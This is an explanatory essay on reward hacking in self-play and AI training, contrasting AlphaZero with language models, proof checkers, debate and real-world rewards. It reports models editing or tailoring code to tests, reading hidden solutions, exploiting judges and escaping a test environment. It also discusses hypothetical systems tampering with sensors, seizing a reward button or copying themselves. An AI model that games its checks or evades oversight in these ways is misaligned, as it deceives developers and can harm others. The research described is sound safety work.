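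The filter was fairly crude. A program that prints one output 90 percent of the time and another the rest of the time would pass it 82 percent of the time. To test how much leakage the loop could tolerate, Pu and colleagues let a fixed share of the rejected programs through and rewarded the solver for agreeing with the proposer's own claims. With a 5 percent leak, test accuracy was almost unchanged at 67 percent, but the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training exercises grew from 16 to 44 points. Test accuracy was still 65 percent with a 20 percent leak, but fell to 0.4 percent with a 40 percent leak. Even at a 40 percent leak, the average over a broader set of tests was slightly above its starting level, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse.

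In another run, they kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then introduced a 5 percent leak. By step 500, accuracy was 48 percent, compared with 69 percent without the leak. Oddly, the late leak did more damage than the same leak from the beginning, though this may be chance variation between runs.

### Does the reward need ground truth?

These results suggest that AlphaZero's true reward does not fully explain how it differs from a language model trained against a reward model. Replacing true outputs with agreement lowered performance by only four points in Python when the filter was on, and true outputs did not prevent collapse when it was off. Pu and colleagues conclude that the choice of training data matters more than the reward, and that researchers trying to stabilize self-play have wrongly concentrated on the reward.

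But the filter is a source of ground truth. It runs every program and guarantees that each exercise has one right answer, though the agreement reward doesn't use that answer. This means correct answers all match, while mistakes often differ. Suppose 6 of 16 answers are correct and the other 10 are all different. Each correct answer gets a reward of 0.375 and each wrong one about 0.06, so training reinforces the correct answer. If those 10 answers shared a mistake, each would get 0.625 and training would reinforce the mistake instead.

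The small language also provides evidence for true rewards. Its outputs were unambiguous even without the filter, yet whether the solver collapsed still depended on the choice of reward. However, the solver with true rewards and no filter did not clearly improve. It scored 50 and 58 percent, close to the original 53 given a margin of error of about 8 points on 150 test expressions. The filter may therefore have helped the solver learn even in a language with no ambiguous outputs, perhaps by removing invalid expressions such as divisions by zero.

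A reward can be unsafe even when the task has a definite answer. The school mathematics problems in Zhou's experiments all had one right answer, yet training on a judge's verdicts still rewarded plausible errors. Pu and colleagues did not test a judge, and they used only one small model on one kind of exercise.

Ground truth can arguably enter a self-play loop at two points, when the system selects its tasks and when it scores its answers. Go provides it at both, because every legal game is a valid exercise and the rules determine who won. For a summary or a business plan, a developer has neither a way to filter tasks nor a ground-truth reward, because no program can be run twice to check whether the task has a single right answer.

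Despite a strict filter, the Python loop stopped improving late in training, when fewer than 1 percent of the proposer's exercises entered the training data. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the proposer's limited ability to invent new problems of suitable difficulty. Self-play in Go has less trouble with this because new games don't have to be invented.

### A Go program that can edit the scoreboard

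So far the player has had no way to alter the scorer. Suppose instead that training reads the winner of each Go game from a file, and that the program can use a turn to write its own name in that file rather than place a stone. Nothing in its training favors this action at first, but the random noise in its search eventually leads the program to try it. The file then shows a win, however bad the program's position was, and the value network learns to predict a win after that action.

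In an even position, an ordinary move has a value near 0 and editing the file has a value of 1. The search therefore selects the edit, and more search makes it do so more reliably.

The value network predicts the recorded result perfectly, so it is not making an error, but that result no longer depends on who won at Go. In the earlier example, 500 results were enough to expose an overrated position. Here all 500 would be recorded as wins, and self-play would reinforce editing the file instead of correcting it. If both copies of the program could edit the file, the recorded winner would be whichever copy edited it last, and training would do little to teach either one Go.

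A network with random starting weights might take a long time to discover a trick that requires several precise steps. Language models may find such a trick much sooner because they have already learned a lot about files, tests and scoring scripts from their training text. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that scoring functions must resist subversion by the models they grade, and that this is especially difficult when an agent can write and run code.

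### When language models can reach their tests

In ordinary software projects, the tests that grade a program often sit in the same folders as the code, where a language model can read and change them. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often models take advantage of this. They altered the tests in two existing collections of programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. For example, a test might require a function to report that 7 is not a prime number. They told the models to give the instructions priority and not to modify the tests, so a model could pass only by disobeying.

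When the researchers changed one expected value per task, GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the altered tasks from real software projects, but only 2.9 percent of those from a set of short, self-contained problems. Some models changed the tests, while others wrote code that produced the required result only for the tested cases.

Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them and preserved performance on normal tasks, but models could still tailor their code to the tests they saw. Hiding the tests reduced successful gaming to nearly zero but also reduced legitimate performance somewhat. Tests cover only some inputs, so a model that can read them may pass without solving the problem. Go avoids this problem even though every player knows exactly how the game is scored, because its rules cover every finished position.

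More attempts had mixed effects, much as more search does with a reward model. When models could submit repeatedly, with feedback on failed tests, their average pass rate on normal tasks rose from 80 to 83 percent, but their rate of gaming on one set of altered tasks also rose, from 33 to 38 percent.

Stricter instructions also reduced GPT-5's rate on the short problems with contradictory tests, from 92 percent to 1 percent. But a developer can forbid a specific shortcut only after thinking of it. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) examined this limit by leaving the solutions and tests for 89 computing tasks in an administrator's folder. When given no warning, five recent models opened these files in 23 to 48 percent of runs. A general warning to avoid unintended solutions lowered the rate to between 12 and 25 percent for four of the models, but Gemini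 3.1 Pro's rose from 48 to 60 percent. When the instructions named the folder and forbade the models to read it, the rate fell below 5 percent for the other four and to 16 percent for Gemini.

Some of the unwarned cases were arguably not cheating. In one, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. The rates also depend heavily on the test. Roth and colleagues found that four of the models gamed 78 to 100 percent of the tasks they tried in ImpossibleBench, but at most 2 percent in another benchmark, EvilGenie.

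The newest models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate for Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, is 8.0 percent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports rates from the same benchmark of 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. However, a model's low rate of cheating does not make the scorer any harder to exploit.

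Developers can also make the scorer harder for the model to reach. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on tasks such as analysing logs and building data pipelines. Hardening the environment cut the share of runs with an exploit by 5.7 percentage points, which implies a fall from about 6.5 to 0.8 percent. It did not reduce task success. In one task, OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers and copied them. When Thaman removed the folder containing the file, o3 did the work properly.

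Thaman also compared two DeepSeek models that began from the same pretrained network. The one trained by reinforcement learning exploited the environment in 13.9 percent of runs, compared with 0.6 percent for the one trained mainly on demonstrations. Their training differed in other ways, but the gap is what one would expect if reinforcement learning rewarded shortcuts that worked.

Engineers have to build and maintain the barrier around a test, and it can fail. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that hardening generally reduces gaming, but that models often look for another route when one is blocked. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests. AlphaZero could not have done this,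 because its only possible actions in Go were to place a stone or pass.

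## Proof checkers, debate and real-world results as final scores

### Search inside a proof checker

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write theorems and proofs for a computer to check. They usually build a proof from short commands called tactics. Each tactic changes the list of remaining goals, for example by splitting "P and Q" into one goal for P and another for Q, and the proof is complete when no goals are left. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, then accepts or rejects the whole proof. A proof search can use this outcome as its final score, just as a game search uses the result of a finished game.

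AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system modeled on AlphaZero, treats proving a theorem as a one-player game. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes its 3-billion-parameter network, which takes the current goals as input and produces a policy that suggests tactics and a value that estimates how many more the proof will need. A tree search tries the suggested tactics in Lean, which works out the resulting goals exactly and rejects any tactic that doesn't apply. If a tactic splits a goal into several, every part needs a proof, so the search values the position by its hardest part.

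Errors in the value network do less harm in AlphaProof than in Go. AlphaZero must play a move when its simulations run out, even if the scores behind the move are wrong. AlphaProof never commits to a tactic. It keeps one search tree for the whole attempt and stops only when it finds a proof or a disproof, or runs out of computing budget. If the network wrongly rates a hopeless set of goals as five tactics from a proof, the search may waste thousands of simulations there, but it cannot return a false theorem.

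The developers still had to guard against false proofs. During the search, AlphaProof uses a private axiom to close the goals it is not working on, and a proof that kept this axiom could have any conclusion, even a false one. A separate run of Lean therefore checks every finished proof and confirms that it relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Every game of Go starts from an empty board, but mathematics has no single starting position that leads to every problem. So DeepMind had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, in several versions each, which gave about 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them and trained on its successes. Mistranslations did little harm at this stage. If changing "positive integer" to "integer" made a statement false, AlphaProof could still learn from disproving it.

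AlphaProof discards failed attempts, so its network gets no labels on the dead ends it overrated. By contrast, when AlphaZero overrates a position and loses, the loss corrects its value network. AlphaProof still solved more problems when given more computing power. The table shows the percentage of problems solved from past International Mathematical Olympiads (excluding geometry) and from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

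| Computing power per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 minutes on one chip | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search, 12 hours | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Extra training on the problem, 50 days | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Extra training on the problem, 500 days | 58.3 | 56.1 |

The first two rows differ only in the amount of search. In the last two, AlphaProof also trained on hundreds of thousands of variants of each problem, such as simpler cases. A search can apparently work with an evaluator that doesn't learn from its failures, as long as a checker determines what counts as success.

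At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the five problems outside geometry, after two or three days of extra training on each. A separate program solved the geometry problem, and their combined score of 28 out of 42 was at silver-medal level. *Aristotle* (2025) reports gold-medal-level results on the 2025 problems from a system that, like AlphaProof, combines search with Lean. Developers now also train AI systems for new mathematical research, according to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026).

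### Self-play with verified programs

Proof checkers can also check computer programs. In *Propose, Solve, Verify*, Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) built a self-play loop around Verus, which checks Rust programs. A proposer writes a specification, a formal statement of which inputs a program must accept and what must be true of its output. A solver then writes a program and a proof that it meets the specification. Unlike ordinary tests, Verus accepts the program only if the proof holds for every permitted input.

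The solver, a 3-billion-parameter language model, makes ten attempts at each specification and trains on at most one accepted solution. Its success rate measures how hard the specification was, which helps the proposer write new ones at several levels of difficulty. Verus sometimes rejects a correct program because the proof lacks a step, so the researchers trained only on accepted programs and did not penalize rejected ones.

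The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt. The solver had practiced on the specifications in the first column, though without human solutions. The other two columns cover new problems adapted from two standard programming tests.

| Method | Practiced problems | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, no training | 24.1 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| Training on the original problems only | 34.5 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
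| Self-play with verification | 65.6 | 25.3 | 16.2 |
| Self-play without verification | 31.8 | 11.3 | 7.8 |

Without verification, the solver did about as well with the thousands of new problems as it did when trained on the original problems alone, or worse. But it didn't collapse the way the Python solver did when Pu and colleagues removed their filter, possibly because Wilf and colleagues restart each round from the original model, so harmful changes don't build up in its weights.

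More frequent updates also helped. The solver reached 21.0 percent on the practiced problems when it received 1,000 new problems in one round, and 42.3 percent when the researchers spread the 1,000 over five rounds.

### What a checker leaves unscored

A checker confirms that an output meets its specification, but not that the specification captures what someone wanted. Wilf and colleagues give a specification for a function that finds the largest number in a list. It requires that no number in the list is greater than the result, and that the result is in the list. Together these conditions allow only the right answer. If the programmer forgets the second condition, a program that always returns 2,147,483,647, the largest number the format can hold, passes for every list. Verus would be correct to accept this program, and a search for acceptable programs would probably find it early because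 it is one line long.

Translation into Lean has the same weakness. On 50 representative Olympiad problems, AlphaProof's translator produced a correct formal statement 60 percent of the time (81 percent in algebra and 33 percent in combinatorics). That was good enough to generate practice problems, but a proof of the wrong statement doesn't answer the original question. Experts translated the 2024 Olympiad problems by hand.

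Someone therefore still has to judge whether the formal statement is the right one. This is usually a much smaller job than judging the proof, which may be long and strange, and they can do it before any search begins, when there is no output optimized for approval to mislead them. But a checker does not score whether a theorem is interesting, which Hubert and colleagues leave as an open question.

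### Debate as self-play before a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to train a system against an opponent, as AlphaZero does, on questions that have no formal specification. Two copies of an AI system answer a question and take turns arguing, and a human judge decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. Each copy is trained to win. The paper describes AlphaZero as the same model with the rules of Go in place of the judge. A beginner can't tell whether one of AlphaZero's moves is good, but can count the score once two copies have played the game to the end.

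Debate can narrow a dispute in a similar way. Suppose Alice gives a false count of the prime numbers among the first 1,048,576 whole numbers. She must then say how many lie in each half of the range. If these two counts add up to her false total, at least one of them must be wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice splits that half again, and after 20 splits only one number is left. The judge only has to check that the counts add up at each split and whether the last number is prime.

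For debate to work in general, it must be harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues call this their central claim and say that whether it holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. It holds in the primes example because a false total always contains a false part that Bob can find. It can fail if the honest debater knows that one step of a misleading thousand-step argument is wrong but can't tell which. Researchers call this problem obfuscated arguments. It can also fail if the honest debater finds the flaw but the judge doesn't believe it is one.

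Theorists have made progress on the first problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives conditions under which the debater with the correct answer has the higher expected payoff, even with limited computing power. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes a simpler protocol with worst-case guarantees, but only for sufficiently stable problems, roughly those in which small errors about the parts do not overturn the conclusion. In these theorems the judge follows a set procedure. They do not show that a person or a language model will follow it when a skilled debater is trying to win.

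### A critic that trains with the policy

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) tested debate as a training method on competition-style mathematics. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, with a language model as the judge.) One Gemini model acted as both the generator, which solved a problem, and the critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. A smaller, frozen Gemini model voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. If six votes favored the generator, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

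Without a critic, the generator learned to exploit the judge. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell while the reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7 percent and largely stayed there. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap in peak accuracy. Avoiding the decline is more useful than the slightly higher peak, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

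The critic had to learn alongside the generator. In preliminary runs, a frozen critic was no better than having none. Similarly, a fixed opponent would soon stop finding new weaknesses in a Go program.

But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favored length. A limit of 150 words or fewer prevented this, but it left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably end in this kind of exploitation unless developers restrict the players. When they weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning, the critic invented quotations from the solution and the judge often believed them. Letting the generator reply made up for much of this weakness.

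Another experiment counts against the claim that refuting a lie is easier than lying. The researchers rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong, and the critic improved only slowly. The same model learned to recognize correct solutions accurately when it acted as the judge, so persuading this judge was apparently harder than recognizing the truth.

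*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) finds that a critic can help only if it is better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Human and AI judges of debates

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested debates on 507 people in five experiments. The questions were about scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements instead, accuracy did not improve.

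The researchers had arranged for about half the participants to begin with a false belief about the topic. The debates moved people towards the truth, but only 57.6 percent of their verdicts were correct. With about 100 people per experiment, that is not clearly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Combining several people's verdicts by a weighted vote raised accuracy to 65.3 percent.

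AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly help. When panels of similar judges discussed the question, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it.

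If a judge prefers long or confident arguments, both debaters will learn to make them, and holding more debates does not remove the preference. Having the judge commit to an answer first worked on school mathematics, but it helps little on questions the judge can't answer alone.

### Amplifying the judge

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) borrowed a different part of AlphaZero, training the policy to match the search. In their method, iterated amplification, a person working with several copies of the model replaces the search. The person breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives these to the copies, and combines their answers. The model learns to produce the combined answer directly, and the person can then use copies of the improved model on harder questions.

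This loop has no equivalent of a final result. The only standard for a good answer is how the person divides questions and combines the answers. For the method to work, the person and the copies must do better together than one copy does alone, and the model must be trained on every kind of smaller question that comes up.

Mistakes must also not accumulate from one level to the next. Suppose each combined answer depends on ten smaller ones and is wrong if any of them is wrong, and the person combining them notices no mistakes. If the model gets 1 percent of the smaller questions wrong, about 10 percent of the combined answers will be wrong. If the model learns to reproduce those answers and the person uses them in groups of ten for the next level, about 63 percent will be wrong. In Go, many such errors would show up as lost games.

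The experiments covered five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned them almost as quickly as it did when trained on correct answers, and it needed tens of thousands of examples of how to divide a question instead of tens of millions of solved questions. But a program written for each task divided the questions, using a method that was correct by design. Christiano and colleagues say the results give no evidence about whether people can divide real questions this way.

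### Learning from measured consequences

A judge could also wait for real-world results. Christiano and colleagues mention judging an economic policy by several years of growth, but they consider this feedback very slow to learn from. Silver and Sutton argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) for building AI systems around feedback from real-world results. Silver led the work on AlphaZero, and Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning.

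Silver and Sutton object to rewards that depend on a person's opinion of an action before anyone has seen its effects. Someone who eats a cake can report how it tastes, while an expert who only reads the recipe has to guess. If training rewards only what experts already approve of, a system can't discover a method that they underrate. Silver and Sutton would instead use measurements, such as exam results for a language tutor or the strength of a new material.

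No single measurement captures what a user wants, so a neural network would combine several into one reward. If a user asks to become fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The system would adjust the combination using the user's reports of how satisfied they were. Silver and Sutton expect this to correct many badly chosen rewards by trial and error. For example, a system making too many paperclips would change course when people showed concern. Silver and Sutton add that there is no guarantee of perfect alignment.

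When real-world results serve as the final score, the system is scored only on what the instruments measure. It can also interfere with those measurements, which it can't do with the rules of Go. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes, an alignment researcher, argues that a capable system would exploit what the instruments miss. It could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or bribe whoever runs the Spanish exam. A sufficiently powerful system could force the user to exercise and to report satisfaction. Byrnes argues that adjusting the combination of signals doesn't help if every available combination rewards something dangerous.

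Byrnes's second objection would apply even to a perfect reward. A system that plans with a learned value function may overrate a plan unlike any in training. Normally the reward would correct the error afterwards, but if the plan was for the system to copy itself to another computer or rewrite the reward, the correction would come too late.

### Would reward hacking stall capabilities first?

A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested that the problem might limit itself. AlphaZero became superhuman in games whose scores are almost impossible to cheat. If reinforcement learning on other tasks mostly teaches systems to produce research papers that look good and programs that don't work, those systems may never become extremely capable. Developers would have to solve much of the reward problem to make further progress, and the solution might also help with alignment.

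Byrnes replied that developers could give a person a reward button to press only after seeing that a plan had worked, however convincing it had sounded beforehand. If the task was to earn a billion dollars, they could first leave the money in the bank for a while and investigate how the system had earned it. People can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. Byrnes argued that this approach would work until the system could seize the button.

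The reader objected that human grading is slow and expensive and removes most of the value of automation. Byrnes answered that the system would still do the whole job, and a human would judge the result only once, at the end. Rewards would then be rare, so the method needs algorithms that can learn long tasks from very little feedback. Byrnes expects developers to invent them on the way to human-level AI, but they do not exist yet.

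They also disagreed about alignment research. Byrnes thought the button would fail there, because people often accept wrong arguments about alignment and there is no measurable result, such as a bank balance, to show who was right. The reader thought that in many fields checking a solution is much easier than finding one. Another commenter expected developers to patch reward hacking well enough for the cases they test, and thought the important question was how capable systems will be when the patches fail.

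The experiment by Kenton and colleagues supports the reader's view on a small scale. Without a critic, exploiting the judge made the model worse at mathematics. But the model trained on correct answers kept more of its ability, which fits Byrnes's point about rewarding only what has worked. Reward hacking is therefore most likely to hold back capabilities in tasks where nobody can see the result even afterwards. Where success eventually becomes visible, as profit does, developers can keep making a system better at achieving it, and unmeasured harm need not slow them down.

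### The cost of a real-world result

Waiting for results makes a reward more trustworthy but reduces how many a system can learn from. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new way of teaching Spanish raises the pass rate from 50 to 55 percent. With 1,800 students taught each way, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.25/1,800 + 0.25/1,800) ≈ 0.017

or about a third of the effect. That is enough to be fairly confident, but it takes 3,600 students and perhaps a school year. AlphaZero's chess training produced 3,600 results in under three seconds, and they cost nothing beyond the computing power.

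Some results can be measured faster. Software error rates are available within minutes, and engineers have used reinforcement learning to cool data centers. Drug trials take much longer, and Silver and Sutton think such delays might make AI safer by limiting how fast AI systems could improve themselves. However, the delays also slow the correction of a bad reward.

They also suggest that a system could learn a model of the world and plan inside it, as MuZero does, to reduce the number of real trials it needs. But MuZero learned its model of Go from real games, which are easy to generate in large numbers, and a model of how students learn would be trained on far less data.

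Real trials can also do lasting damage. A Go program that overrates a move loses only a game, but a medical system that overrates a treatment gets corrective data only after a patient has taken it. Developers can limit the harm by starting with small trials, but these reveal only the errors that appear at a small scale. Nobody can safely carry out the most dangerous plans to check whether the evaluator overrated them.
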